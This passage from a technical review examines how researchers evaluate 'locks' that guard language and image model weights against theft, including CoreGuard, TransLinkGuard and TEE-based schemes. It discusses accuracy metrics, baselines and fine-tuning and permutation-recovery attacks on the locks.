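Here $\rho$ is the largest loss the owner will tolerate and $\gamma$ is the smallest acceptable gap. Wang and colleagues require the gap to hold for every unauthorised model. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, their chosen model scored 80.2% on the altered images and 80.3% on the originals. Other models dropped to about 0.1%, the same as guessing.

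### CoreGuard's sixteen zeros

In CoreGuard, Li and colleagues tested four locked language models on four tasks without authorisation. All 16 scores were 0.00%. With authorisation, the same models scored as follows:

| Model | GSM8k | Spider | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 15.51% | 5.56% | 15.50% | 16.50% |
| Gemma2-2B | 30.10% | 3.52% | 10.50% | 43.21% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 37.13% | 5.15% | 46.00% | 62.11% |
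| LLaMA3-8B | 33.11% | 10.67% | 29.00% | 73.02% |

Since every unauthorised score is zero, $\Delta_{\text{lock}}$ equals the authorised score in each test. It is 73 points for LLaMA3 on SQuAD but only 3.5 for Gemma2 on Spider. If an owner had set $\gamma$ at 10 points, three of the four Spider tests would have failed because the models were already bad at writing database queries. Even a completely broken lock could have raised Gemma2's Spider score only from 0% to 3.52%. The zeros on SQuAD and GSM8k are therefore much better evidence that the lock works than the zeros on Spider.

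Each task has its own rule for a correct answer:

- On GSM8k, the model's final answer to a mathematics problem has to match the right one.
- On Spider, the model's database query has to match a reference query. A query that is written differently may fail even if it would fetch the right data.
- On PubMedQA, the model has to give the right label for a medical question: yes, no or maybe.
- On SQuAD, Li and colleagues compare the model's answer about a passage with a reference answer.

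The number of questions also limits what a zero can establish. Suppose a model's true accuracy is $p$. The chance that it gets all of $n$ questions wrong is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on $p$:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

If the PubMedQA test had 200 questions, as its scores suggest, a score of zero means the true accuracy could be as high as about 1.5%. The model would still be useless to a thief at that level. With only 20 questions, the true accuracy could be as high as about 14%.

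### When zero is lower than guessing

Someone who guesses among three equally common answers will be right a third of the time, so zero is a strange score for a multiple-choice test. Clifford and colleagues define a hard lock as one that leaves an unauthorised user no better off than random guessing. Their formal definition uses a scale on which guessing scores 0. One simple way to convert an accuracy $a$ to such a scale, if guessing gives $c$, is

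$$
\frac{a - c}{1 - c}
$$

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 10%, which is rescaled to 0, and an accuracy of 55% is rescaled to 0.5. The paper's own hard locks reduced accuracy exactly to the guessing level. An image classifier that scored 95.4% before locking scored 10% with its weights scrambled, and 10% again after the weights were unscrambled with the wrong device's fingerprint.

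Wang and colleagues use a similar baseline for AdaLoc, the lock that withholds a small share of the weights. They compare the locked model with one whose weights are all zero. That model gives the same answer to every input, so it also scores at the guessing level if the answers are all equally common. They also prove that removing the largest weights lowers the upper limit on how much the network's output varies. But a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which class that is, so the measured drop in accuracy is much better evidence for the lock than the proof is.

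When some answers are more common than others, the accuracy of a model that has stopped working can depend heavily on which answer it repeats. In MRPC, a test that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, about two thirds of the correct answers are "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would therefore score roughly 68%, and one that always answers "no" would score roughly 32%. Clifford and colleagues locked BERT for MRPC, and their figures imply an unauthorised accuracy of about 68% for some versions of the lock and 32% for others. They treat the lower accuracy as a bigger loss of performance, but the locked models were probably repeating a single answer in both cases, which would make them equally useless.

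A score far below the guessing level can mean that the model's output is malformed or that the lock steers it towards wrong answers. A thief can sometimes recover the right answers from wrong ones, but not from malformed output. If a locked model answered every yes-or-no question clearly and scored 0%, he could reverse each answer and score 100%. Knowing that one answer is wrong helps less when there are more classes, so he would learn little from the answers of Authority Backdoor's ten-class model, which scores 6%.

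### How scoring shaped the PubMedQA result

The PubMedQA results show how much the scoring rule can affect these figures. Random guessing would give about 33%, yet Qwen2 scored 15.5% and Gemma2 10.5% with full authorisation. The original models scored the same, so the lock did not cause the low scores. LLaMA3 also scored below 33%. Only ChatGLM3, at 46%, did better than guessing, but this was still below the roughly 55% that always answering yes would score on the dataset's expert-labelled questions.

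Li and colleagues do not explain these scores. The most likely reason is that the models often answered in a form that the scoring rule didn't accept, such as a cautious paragraph instead of one word. Gemma2 may also have answered "maybe" to almost every question, which would be correct for about 11% of them. In either case, the figure partly measures whether a model follows the expected format, which makes it a weaker measure of medical knowledge.

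A locked model that always gave the same label would have scored at least 11% on this task, and one that gave labels at random would have scored about a third. A score of exactly 0% therefore almost certainly means that the locked models hardly ever produced a recognisable label.

The TransLinkGuard tests support this reading, although they measure accuracy after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues gave three smaller models a classification head, a final layer that scores each possible label. A model with this layer always picks a label, even if the rest of the network is scrambled. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker's copies of the locked models scored between 33% and 48%. On PubMedQA, where two larger models had to write their answers as text, the attacker's copies scored 0%. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but both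 results are close to what an attacker without any weights would get. The raw figures alone might suggest that the lock leaks a good deal on MNLI and nothing on PubMedQA.

A refusal also counts as zero accuracy. *Locket* (2025) describes a method that locks individual skills within a language model, and it counts a skill as fully locked when the model refuses every request to use it. With mathematics locked, one model's score on that skill fell from 0.40 to 0.00, while its score for database queries went from 0.93 to 0.95. A model that refuses may still have the ability, as with the greeting-locked models in Identity Lock. A model that writes gibberish may have it too. Both get the same accuracy score, although a thief would have to recover the ability differently in each case.

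### Measures for text and images

Many uses of a generative model have no single right answer, so researchers replace accuracy with other measures. For language models, the usual one is perplexity, which depends on the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token $t_i$ of some real text:

$$
\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)
$$

If a model gives each correct token a probability of one in five, its perplexity is 5. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction gives 1. Perplexity also has a guessing level. A model that considers every token in its vocabulary equally likely has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 for Llama 3.

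Even after LoREnc raised its perplexity by 8,793, Llama 3 therefore still predicted text better than blind guessing would. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) reports a perplexity of 1.25 million for a locked version of Llama 3.2, a small model with about the same vocabulary. That is worse than blind guessing, which means the model gave high probability to wrong tokens. The higher perplexity doesn't make K-OTG a hundred times stronger than LoREnc, because neither model would produce text worth reading.

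Very large perplexities are hard to interpret because a few very bad predictions can dominate the average. If a model gives nine tokens out of ten a probability of one in five, but gives the tenth a probability of one in $10^{20}$, its perplexity is about 426, even though most of its predictions are good. A modest rise can also mislead. Ahn and colleagues measured a rise of only 120 for GPT-2, even though LoREnc had reduced its output to little more than quotation marks. Perplexity also measures how well the model predicts existing text, which is only indirectly related to whether it can solve a problem or follow an instruction.

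Scores for summaries usually count how much wording the model's summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words can score badly, and some of these measures give even good summaries scores near zero. On BLEU, one of these measures, Khan's locked Llama model scored 0.000 both with and without the key, as did the original model. $\Delta_{\text{lock}}$ is therefore zero, and the result is no evidence that the lock works. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the two summaries share, was more informative, with the locked model scoring 0.257 with the key and 0.000 without it.

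Ahn and colleagues use two measures for images. One is the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The locked Stable Diffusion still scored 0.118. A ruined picture evidently doesn't score zero, so this figure is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the score for pure noise or for good pictures paired with the wrong prompts. CLIP can also give a high score to an ugly picture that shows the right things.

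LPIPS uses a neural network to compare two images. Identical images score 0, and larger numbers mean a greater difference. Ahn and colleagues compared the locked model's pictures with the original model's pictures for the same prompts and found an average score of 0.827. With the keys and adapters, the score was 0.000. LPIPS is a good way to check authorised use, since an authorised model should produce the same picture as the original. It is less good for unauthorised use, because a high score shows that the picture has changed but not that it has become useless. Two excellent photographs of different dogs can also have a high LPIPS score.

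### Why a zero is easy to get

A locked model must score badly when run without authorisation, or a thief could get good answers from it. But a bad score is easy to produce, because a neural network stops working when its weights are sufficiently disordered. The score also doesn't measure how hard the lock is to undo, since it is the same whether restoring the weights takes seconds or centuries.

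Two permutation locks can have the same unauthorised accuracy even if one is much easier to break by guessing. Suppose a lock moves every row of a weight matrix down by the same secret number of places. The model would presumably score 0% without authorisation, as with CoreGuard. But a matrix with 4,096 rows has only 4,095 such shifts, so a thief who tested one per second would find the right one within a little over an hour. A lock that put the same rows in a random order would presumably also score 0%, but it would have far too many possible orders to test.

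In LLA, for example, Li and colleagues tried 100 random keys on their secret shuffle and 100 on the version that flips signs, and the model was consistently damaged in both cases. The two versions were equally good by this measure, although an attack could recover the entire key only from the sign-flipping version. The compression locks that random noise can largely undo also did well against direct use.

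K-OTG may be even easier to undo. It adds software just before the model's final layer, which scrambles the internal values unless the request comes with the right key. In normal service, the software generates no answer to an unauthorised request and returns a marker that means "blocked". Khan states that this assumes nobody can bypass the software, which is reasonable on a company's own server. But a thief with all the files could try deleting the added software, and the zeros don't indicate how well the model would then work.

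### What a fuller test would include

CoreGuard's test covers several tasks and reports authorised and unauthorised scores side by side, which some papers do not. The results would be more informative if they also included the guessing level for each task, the score for always giving the most common answer, the number of questions and a few samples of the locked model's output. For multiple-choice tasks, the tester could also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes", "no" and "maybe", instead of relying on its written answer. This would reveal any knowledge that the scoring rule misses when the written answer is malformed.

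Testers should try wrong keys as well as no key. Khan gives separate keys for general, coding and mathematical requests and tests each key on each kind of request. In the Llama version, the right key unlocked 93% to 96% of the prompts and the wrong ones 3% to 8%. The idea is good, but the paper's test sets are tiny. The school mathematics test was planned to have 20 questions, and the scores of 94.4% for the original model and 66.7% for the authorised one look like 17 and 12 right answers out of 18. The 28-point $\Delta_{\text{orig}}$ would then be a difference of five questions.

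Average accuracy over wrong keys can be low even if a few of them work. Li and colleagues report the average of 10 random keys for the main LLA test. Their test with 100 keys included a weaker version of the lock, without the rotation that spreads out the largest values. With some wrong keys, the model still performed fairly well under that version, because those keys happened to leave most of the important neurons in their original places. A thief needs only one such key, so the best score among the wrong keys matters more than the average.

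It would also help to test a permutation lock with partly correct keys. A tester could put 50%, 90% and then 99% of the positions in the correct order and measure the accuracy each time. If the model works again at 90%, a thief doesn't have to reconstruct the order perfectly. Owners should also repeat the tests whenever they update the model, since routine fine-tuning disabled three older locks in the AdaLoc experiments.

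## How are locks compared with no protection and with black-box access?

A locked model that gets every question wrong may still be worth stealing, because a thief can train it further. The standard test of a lock therefore simulates a thief who copies all the weights he can read and fine-tunes the copy on a task of his choice. Researchers compare his accuracy with what he would get both from the unprotected model and without seeing any of the model's weights.

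### The fine-tuning attack

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, used this attack on image classifiers that a trusted execution environment (TEE) partly protects. The TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard papers adapted it for language models. It has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the model's architecture from the parts he can see and builds an empty model of the same shape, called a surrogate.
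2. He copies every readable weight into its place in the surrogate. If the TEE hides some of the weights, he fills the gaps with random numbers or with weights from a public model.
3. He trains the surrogate on examples of his task, usually adjusting all of its weights.

A permutation lock leaves every weight readable, so the attacker's copy has no gaps. If he copies LLaMA3-8B locked with CoreGuard, his surrogate starts with the weights of 16 layers in working order and those of the other 16 in the secret order. He doesn't try to find that order, and relies on training to adjust the weights until the two halves work together.

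The attacker's data varies between tests. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the attacker queries the protected model with images amounting to less than 1% of the training set and uses its outputs as labels. In TransLinkGuard's test, the attacker has a similar share of the data with correct labels, and in CoreGuard's, the attacker has all of it.

### The two baselines

The no-shield baseline is the attacker's accuracy when the owner ships the model unprotected. The attacker then has all the true weights, so no lock should give him higher accuracy. The black-box baseline is his accuracy when he gets no weights from the device. No lock should reduce his accuracy below this baseline, because he could always ignore what he has copied and train without it. In the lock papers, Li and colleagues call the black-box baseline the upper bound because they are measuring protection, but it is the lower bound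 on the attacker's accuracy.

Neither baseline is a strict limit, because training results vary somewhat by chance and bad starting weights can be worse than none. In one CoreGuard test, the attacker scored 30.3% against a weak defence and 28.5% with no defence. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe their black-box baseline as an empirical reference point, not a formal bound.

Most papers summarise the result as a relative attack accuracy:

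$$
\text{relative attack accuracy} = \frac{\text{attack accuracy against the defence}}{\text{attack accuracy under the black-box baseline}}
$$

A value of 1 means that the exposed weights didn't help the attacker. Xiong and colleagues report a value below 1 for LoRO (0.94) and values of at least 3.37 for earlier methods. But 0.94 is no safer than 1, since an attacker can ignore disguised weights that don't help.

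### CoreGuard's sixteen tests

Li and colleagues tested CoreGuard on four models and four tasks. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the attacker's accuracy was 51.81% with no shield, 6.34% against CoreGuard and 5.41% under the black-box baseline. This gives the two ratios in the paper:

$$
\frac{51.81}{5.41} = 9.58, \qquad \frac{6.34}{5.41} = 1.17
$$

The ratio doesn't show how close the attacker came to having the unprotected model. For that, we can calculate the share of the gap between the baselines that he recovered:

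$$
\frac{6.34 - 5.41}{51.81 - 5.41} = 2\%
$$

These are the results for all the schemes, recalculated from the individual scores:

| Scheme | Average attack accuracy | Relative attack accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 51.8% | 9.58 | 100% |
| NPLO (adapters in the TEE) | 51.9% | 9.59 | 100% |
| DarkneTZ (last layer in the TEE) | 47.5% | 8.77 | 91% |
| Serdab (first layer in the TEE) | 45.9% | 8.48 | 87% |
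| SOTER (a fifth of the layers in the TEE) | 43.8% | 8.09 | 83% |
| CoreGuard | 6.3% | 1.17 | 2% |
| Second half of the model in the TEE | 6.2% | 1.14 | 2% |
| ShadowNet | 5.9% | 1.09 | 1% |
| TransLinkGuard | 5.8% | 1.07 | 1% |
| Black-box | 5.4% | 1.00 | 0% |

Two of the published ratios differ slightly from these. The paper gives 8.43 for DarkneTZ, which puts it just below Serdab instead of above it. It gives 1.18 for hiding the second half of the model, which puts that scheme just above CoreGuard instead of below it. The ratios within each pair are close in both versions.

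The scheme that puts the second half of the model in the TEE is the most useful comparison for CoreGuard. Both leave the first half readable, but CoreGuard also leaves the second half readable, with its weights shuffled into a secret order. The attacker did about equally well against both, so the shuffled weights hardly helped him. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't undo the shuffling, but little evidence of how well CoreGuard would resist an attacker who tries to work out the order first.

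### What the averages hide

The individual results vary more than a ratio of 1.17 suggests. With ChatGLM3-6B on GSM8k, the attacker scored 1.04% against CoreGuard and 0.23% under the black-box baseline, a ratio of 4.5. The difference is trivial, though the ratio could suggest a serious leak. On the standard GSM8k test of about 1,300 questions, it is roughly 14 right answers compared with 3. With no shield, the attacker scored 55.95%, or over 700 right answers.

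Averaging the accuracies before dividing prevents such cases from dominating, but gives more weight to tasks with high black-box accuracy. The four PubMedQA tests contribute 39% of the total black-box accuracy, and the four GSM8k tests contribute 8%. On GSM8k alone, the attacker averaged 3.4% against CoreGuard and 1.8% under the black-box baseline, a relative accuracy of nearly 1.9. Across the 16 tests, the attacker's accuracy against CoreGuard was above the black-box baseline in 11, below it in four and equal to it in one, where both were zero.

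Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the ratio for each test and then average the ratios. This method would give CoreGuard 1.76 rather than 1.17, leaving out the test where both scores are zero. It would also raise the no-shield figure from 9.58 to about 37, mostly because of two tests in which the black-box attacker scored under 0.25%. Readers therefore can't compare ratios from the two papers directly, even for the same defence.

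It is also hard to tell whether CoreGuard's 1.17 is really different from 1. If the PubMedQA test had 200 questions, as the scores suggest, Gemma2's scores of 12.0% against CoreGuard and 6.5% under the black-box baseline are 24 and 13 right answers. The paper gives a margin with each score, but for the low scores the margin is nearly always 3% or 4% of the score, as in 12.00 ± 0.48 and 3.50 ± 0.14. Repeated training runs wouldn't normally vary so regularly, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they got the margins.

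An average over several data sets can also obscure large differences in how much protection each one needs. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of AlexNet, an early image classifier, a TEE has to hide before an attacker does no better than with black-box access. When they hid layers starting from the output end, the TEE had to run the entire network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39% of the arithmetic for two other image data sets. They found no reliable way to predict the amount without running the attack.

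### TransLinkGuard and tasks with high floors

TransLinkGuard's own tests gave an even better ratio, 1.01. But the no-shield ratio was only 2.50, so the scale was much narrower than CoreGuard's. Li and colleagues ran 20 tests on five models, with these results:

| Scheme | Average attack accuracy | Relative attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 71.8% | 2.50 |
| ShadowNet, with its weights decoded | 64.0% | 2.23 |
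| Serdab | 52.0% | 1.81 |
| TransLinkGuard on one layer only | 51.8% | 1.80 |
| SOTER | 49.8% | 1.73 |
| DarkneTZ | 49.8% | 1.73 |
| TransLinkGuard | 29.1% | 1.01 |
| Black-box | 28.7% | 1.00 |

The scale is narrow because nine of the tests ask the model to choose between two or three labels. SST-2, for example, asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and a coin toss would get half of these right. With RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the black-box attacker scored 75.8% on SST-2. Even a perfect attacker could therefore have reached a ratio of only 1.32, and the one with no shield reached 1.24. Separating the tests with fixed labels from the rest shows how much they affect the result:

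| Tests | No shield | TransLinkGuard | Black-box | No-shield ratio | TransLinkGuard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with two or three fixed labels | 89.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| The other eleven | 57.5% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 15.8 | 1.10 |

The nine tests account for 93% of the total black-box accuracy, so they almost entirely determine the published 1.01. The results from the other 11 are more convincing, because the lock still does well there even though an attacker with the unprotected model has far more to gain.

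Even the 1.01 average combines some large differences. With GPT-2 on MNLI, which has three labels, the attacker scored 47.8% against TransLinkGuard and 35.2% under the black-box baseline. With RoBERTa on the same task, the attacker scored 32.8% against TransLinkGuard and 41.7% under the baseline. The GPT-2 result could be a small leak or a lucky training run, but the RoBERTa result offsets it in the average.

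### When the attacker decodes the weights first

ShadowNet's ratio was 2.23 in the TransLinkGuard paper and 1.09 in the CoreGuard paper. The two papers share several authors and tested the same scheme. They differ mainly in what the attacker did before starting to train.

For the TransLinkGuard comparison, Li and colleagues followed Zhang and colleagues in assuming that the attacker had already decoded ShadowNet's disguise, which he can do with the help of a public model. He therefore started with weights close to the original ones. The CoreGuard paper mentions no decoding, and its result suggests that the attacker started training from the disguised weights without decoding them. The amount of data can't explain why CoreGuard's attacker did much worse, because he had the whole training set.

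In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the attacker recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights and reached a relative accuracy of 4.28, the same as with no shield. An attacker who decodes ShadowNet's weights first therefore gains almost as much as he would with no protection, while one who doesn't gains almost nothing.

This is a problem for the permutation locks because their own tests used the weaker attack. In the TransLinkGuard comparison, the attacker started with decoded weights for ShadowNet but still-shuffled weights for TransLinkGuard. Zhou and colleagues used an attack that recovers the order of the weights using a public model. It raised the ratio for TransLinkGuard's permutation from 0.66 to 1.45, compared with 1.46 with no shield.

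How well a lock scores can also depend on which weights the tester considers valuable. Zhang and colleagues' defence, TEESlice, builds on a public model, leaves that model readable on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay inside the TEE. In their tests, where only the private additions were worth stealing, TEESlice had a relative attack accuracy of 1.23. The CoreGuard paper tested a scheme based on TEESlice, which it calls NPLO after the initials of Zhang and colleagues' title. In those tests, where the thief wants the general model underneath, NPLO's ratio was 9.59.

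A ratio somewhat above 1, such as CoreGuard's 1.17, is weak evidence that a defence leaks anything. TEESlice's ratio is 1.23, even though the weights it exposes have never been trained on private data and so shouldn't give the attacker any more information than the public model does.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, extended these tests to more models and got similar results. The older schemes had ratios of 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 for no shield. They say this is because owners train the whole model on private data before deciding which part to hide, so the private information has already spread through all the weights. They argue that any fair test must assume the attacker has public models and data, because anyone can download them.

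### Why CoreGuard's lock starts in the middle

Locked layers still work together if their input is in the secret order, so locking as many layers as possible is not necessarily safest. This would apply to the 31 layers left locked if CoreGuard authorised LLaMA3-8B after the first layer.

The attacker could therefore throw away the first layer and train a new one. In the small example with the weights (3, 1, 0), the old layer would supply (2, 5, 1), and the new one would have to learn to supply (1, 2, 5). The attacker can train it to do this by reducing the errors in the model's final answers, without knowing the secret order.

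Authorisation near the end has the opposite weakness. If only the last layer were locked, the attacker could replace it, as he would with DarkneTZ. In general, if a model has $L$ layers and the first $k$ are readable in normal order, the number he has to relearn is

$$
\min(k,\, L - k)
$$

For LLaMA3-8B this is largest when $k$ is 16, which is where CoreGuard puts the authorisation step. Li and colleagues tested the idea by moving the step to different places in each of their four models and repeating the attack. The attacker's accuracy was highest when the step was near either end of the model and considerably lower when it was in the middle.

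TransLinkGuard's one-layer version had a ratio of 1.80, almost the same as the 1.81 for Serdab, which hides one layer completely inside the TEE. Shuffling a layer protected it about as well as hiding it, but in both cases a single layer was too easy to replace.

The formula assumes that the attacker has to relearn all the layers on one side. The attacker could instead keep both halves and look for the secret order that connects them. Sixteen layers of LLaMA3-8B contain about 3.5 billion weights, whereas the order fits in about 6 KB. Moving authorisation to the middle makes the fine-tuning attack harder, but it doesn't make the order harder to find.

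### Other training methods and amounts of data

Li and colleagues also varied the attack on Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest of their models. They tried fine-tuning with LoRA adapters instead of adjusting every weight, and gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training data. They also locked models that the owner had already customised, either for the attacker's task or for a different one. In every case, the attacker's results stayed close to the black-box baseline and far below the no-shield baseline.

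The LoRA result is unsurprising. A LoRA adapter's two thin matrices can make only a limited number of independent changes to a weight matrix, often a few dozen or fewer, while undoing a random shuffle of 4,096 rows takes roughly 4,000 independent changes. A lock that withstands full fine-tuning would therefore probably withstand LoRA.

The data test is more informative, because a lock could work against an attacker with little data and fail against one with a lot. TransLinkGuard's tests with different amounts of data gave similar results, with the attacker's performance close to the black-box baseline or below it in all cases. So for both locks, the results don't depend on the attacker having few examples for the task.

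But the whole training set for a task can still be small. GSM8k has about 7,500 training problems, a tiny fraction of the text used in a language model's original training. An attacker could first train the locked model on a large amount of free, ordinary text and then fine-tune it on mathematics. Li and colleagues argue that an attack which needs as much data as the original training isn't worth the trouble. That is reasonable, but neither paper explores the wide range between 7,500 problems and full training from scratch.

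### Attackers who start from an open model

In both lock papers, the black-box attacker knows only the model's architecture, so he has to train a language model from scratch on examples of one task. Few thieves would do this when they could download a trained model for free. This weak baseline exaggerates the value of stealing the model, and therefore the usefulness of a lock.

On PubMedQA, CoreGuard's black-box baseline is lower than what an attacker could score without any model. Always answering "yes" would be right on about 55% of the expert-labelled questions, but CoreGuard's black-box attackers scored between 5% and 12%. An attacker with the unprotected Qwen2-0.5B scored 58%, which is 53 points above the published black-box baseline but about three points above always answering "yes".

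Some researchers give the black-box attacker a public model. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker use 1% of the task data to fine-tune the public model from which the owner made the private one. This attacker averaged 62.5% over ten tests, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the private weights, so the no-shield ratio was 1.46. Wang and colleagues, who also assume that owners build on public models, report a similar ratio of 1.70.

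In the same tests, fine-tuning the disguised weights gave an average of only about 40%. The figure for TransLinkGuard's permutation was 41.0%. Zhou and colleagues explain that the disguised weights are a worse starting point than the public model without any stolen weights. A thief would therefore do better to start from the public model than to use the standard fine-tuning attack on these locks.

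The height of the floor depends heavily on the public model. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker scored 15.4% with a ResNet-18, while Zhou and colleagues' scored 68.4% with a much larger vision transformer. Both attackers started from public weights and had at most about 1% of the training data. The no-shield ratio was 5.3 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

Baseline scores also depend on how well the attacker's model is trained, and some in Zhou and colleagues' paper look suspiciously low. Their black-box attacker fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on more than 600 labelled sentences from SST-2 and scored 51.2%, about the same as random guessing. A more carefully trained baseline would probably score higher, which would make the private weights look less valuable. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

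These tests concern private models made from public ones. For someone stealing a general-purpose model, the natural alternative is the best open model he can get, even if it has a different architecture. Li and colleagues don't test this, but their results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that LLaMA3-8B were proprietary and the other models were free. An attacker with the full training data would then have these options:

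| Starting point | GSM8k | Spider | PubMedQA | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B's architecture, no weights | 4.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B locked with CoreGuard | 6.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, free | 40.9% | 39.2% | 69.5% | 64.0% | 53.4% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, free | 56.0% | 35.8% | 71.0% | 68.1% | 57.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B, stolen without a lock | 53.1% | 40.0% | 77.0% | 75.9% | 61.5% |

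An attacker who steals LLaMA3-8B gets ten times the accuracy of the published floor, a gain of 55 points. A fine-tuned ChatGLM3, which is free to use, would come within about four points of the stolen model on average and would beat it on GSM8k. In this example, the lock would therefore protect an advantage of about four points.

The example probably understates the value of a lock to some owners. These four models are fairly close in ability once an attacker has fine-tuned them, but a model trained on private medical or financial data might be much further ahead of open models. An owner can measure this gap without building a lock, by fine-tuning the best open model on the tasks that customers care about and comparing it with the private model.

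A higher floor also makes the standard test very easy to pass. With ChatGLM3 as the baseline, the locked LLaMA3-8B would have a relative attack accuracy of only 0.12. A lock passes whenever fine-tuning the locked weights works less well than downloading a free model, even if a cleverer attacker could undo the lock quickly.

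## Can an attacker recover the secret permutation?

An attacker who works out the secret order in a permutation lock can move the weights back to their original places and run the model without further training. The TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard papers both start their case that he can't do this with the number of possible orders. For a model that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, there are 4,096 factorial, or more than $10^{13{,}000}$, and Li and colleagues conclude that recovering the order is impossible. A 128-bit key, a standard length in modern encryption, has only about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values.

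The number of possible permutations protects the lock only if the attacker has to get the whole order right before he learns anything. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys. A computer testing a billion keys per second would need some 13 billion years to try them all. Yet people solve these puzzles by hand, because the disguised letters keep their old frequencies and neighbours, so a solver can work out one letter at a time. Similarly, if an attacker can recognise each row of a shuffled matrix separately, he has at most $4096 \times 4096$, or about 17 million, pairs to compare, which a computer can do easily.

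The same counting argument has failed in a neighbouring field. In some forms of cryptographic inference, a server runs a private model on a client's encrypted data, and to save time it shows the client the intermediate results in a new random order for each query. Designers of these systems argued that the client could never undo the shuffling, since even 100 numbers have more than $10^{157}$ orders. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, got around the shuffling by making two queries produce almost the same numbers. If one list is (5.01, 1.00, 2.02) and the next is (1.99, 5.00, 1.01), it is easy to match the entries.

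With the lists lined up, the attackers could calculate the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, to within small errors, for about a dollar's worth of queries. They never learned the original order, but the extracted weights were shuffled consistently from layer to layer, so the copy worked. The attack doesn't transfer directly to TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, which are different systems, but it shows that a secret order nobody can guess doesn't by itself stop someone from using the model.

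### Training a stand-in for the secret

Both lock papers test their locks against an attacker who knows how the lock works and tries to imitate the trusted execution environment (TEE). In the TransLinkGuard test, the attacker keeps most of the stolen model fixed. He replaces the last matrix of the feed-forward block and the normalisation after it, which are on either side of the authorisation step, and trains the replacements on his own data. If this worked, the replacements would output features in the order that the next layer requires, and he would not need the TEE.

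Li and colleagues ran this on two models. The table sets the results beside those of their ordinary fine-tuning attack:

| Model and task | No protection | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained stand-in | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 94.03% | 70.76% | 78.12% | 75.80% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 87.77% | 32.82% | 45.40% | 41.69% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 91.14% | 66.98% | 69.75% | 69.33% |
| LLaMA2-7B, SQuAD | 68.34% | 6.91% | 4.91% | 4.51% |
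| LLaMA2-7B, Spider | 35.81% | 4.50% | 6.18% | 3.15% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8k | 42.68% | 0.47% | 5.29% | 1.04% |

The stand-in beat ordinary fine-tuning in five of the six tests and the black-box baseline in all six, but by small margins. On average, the attacker recovered about 6% of the gap between the baseline and the unprotected model, so the lock held. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the attacker has to retrain, which is about a third of the network's weights.

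The CoreGuard paper tests two versions of this attack, each on eight combinations of model and task. In the first, the attacker uses the TEE's inputs and outputs to train a substitute for the permutation matrix, then fine-tunes the model. The model's accuracy averaged 1.0%, compared with 4.7% under the black-box baseline and 53.2% with no protection. Five of the eight scores were exactly zero. In the second, the attacker rebuilds the whole feed-forward block around the authorisation step and trains it. Accuracy averaged 4.2%, still slightly below the black-box baseline.

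An attacker who scores below the black-box baseline would have done better without the stolen weights. These results are therefore good evidence that training a substitute is a bad way to attack CoreGuard, but much weaker evidence that CoreGuard is hard to attack.

Training suits this problem poorly because it produces approximations. Suppose the trained matrix has all its ones in the right places, but every entry that should be zero is off by about 0.01 in one direction or the other. Each output then picks up a little of 4,095 wrong features, and together these amount to noise of about

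$$
0.01 \times \sqrt{4095} \approx 0.64
$$

times the size of a typical feature. Li and colleagues make a similar point, that slight errors in the simulation can ruin the model, and they count it in the lock's favour. But it only protects the lock from attackers who estimate the matrix as a set of numbers. Someone who works out which position goes where ends up with exact ones and zeros.

Neither paper tests an attacker of that kind. The attackers in their experiments don't compare the locked weights with a public model or look for a pattern in the noise that the TEE adds. Two later groups tried these approaches, with very different results.

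### Matching weights to a public model

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. A lock that reorders the columns moves the arrows within the matrix, and one that rescales the columns changes the arrows' lengths, but neither changes their directions. The same is true of rows when a lock reorders them, as TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard do in the matrices that take a block's input.

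This matters because most private models start out as public ones. Fine-tuning adjusts the public weights only slightly, so each private arrow points in nearly the same direction as the public arrow it came from. Here are three arrows with two numbers each:

| Arrow | Public model | Direction | After private fine-tuning | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 18° | (3.1, 0.9) | 16° |
| B | (1, 3) | 72° | (1.1, 3.0) | 70° |
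| C | (−2, 2) | 135° | (−2.1, 1.9) | 138° |

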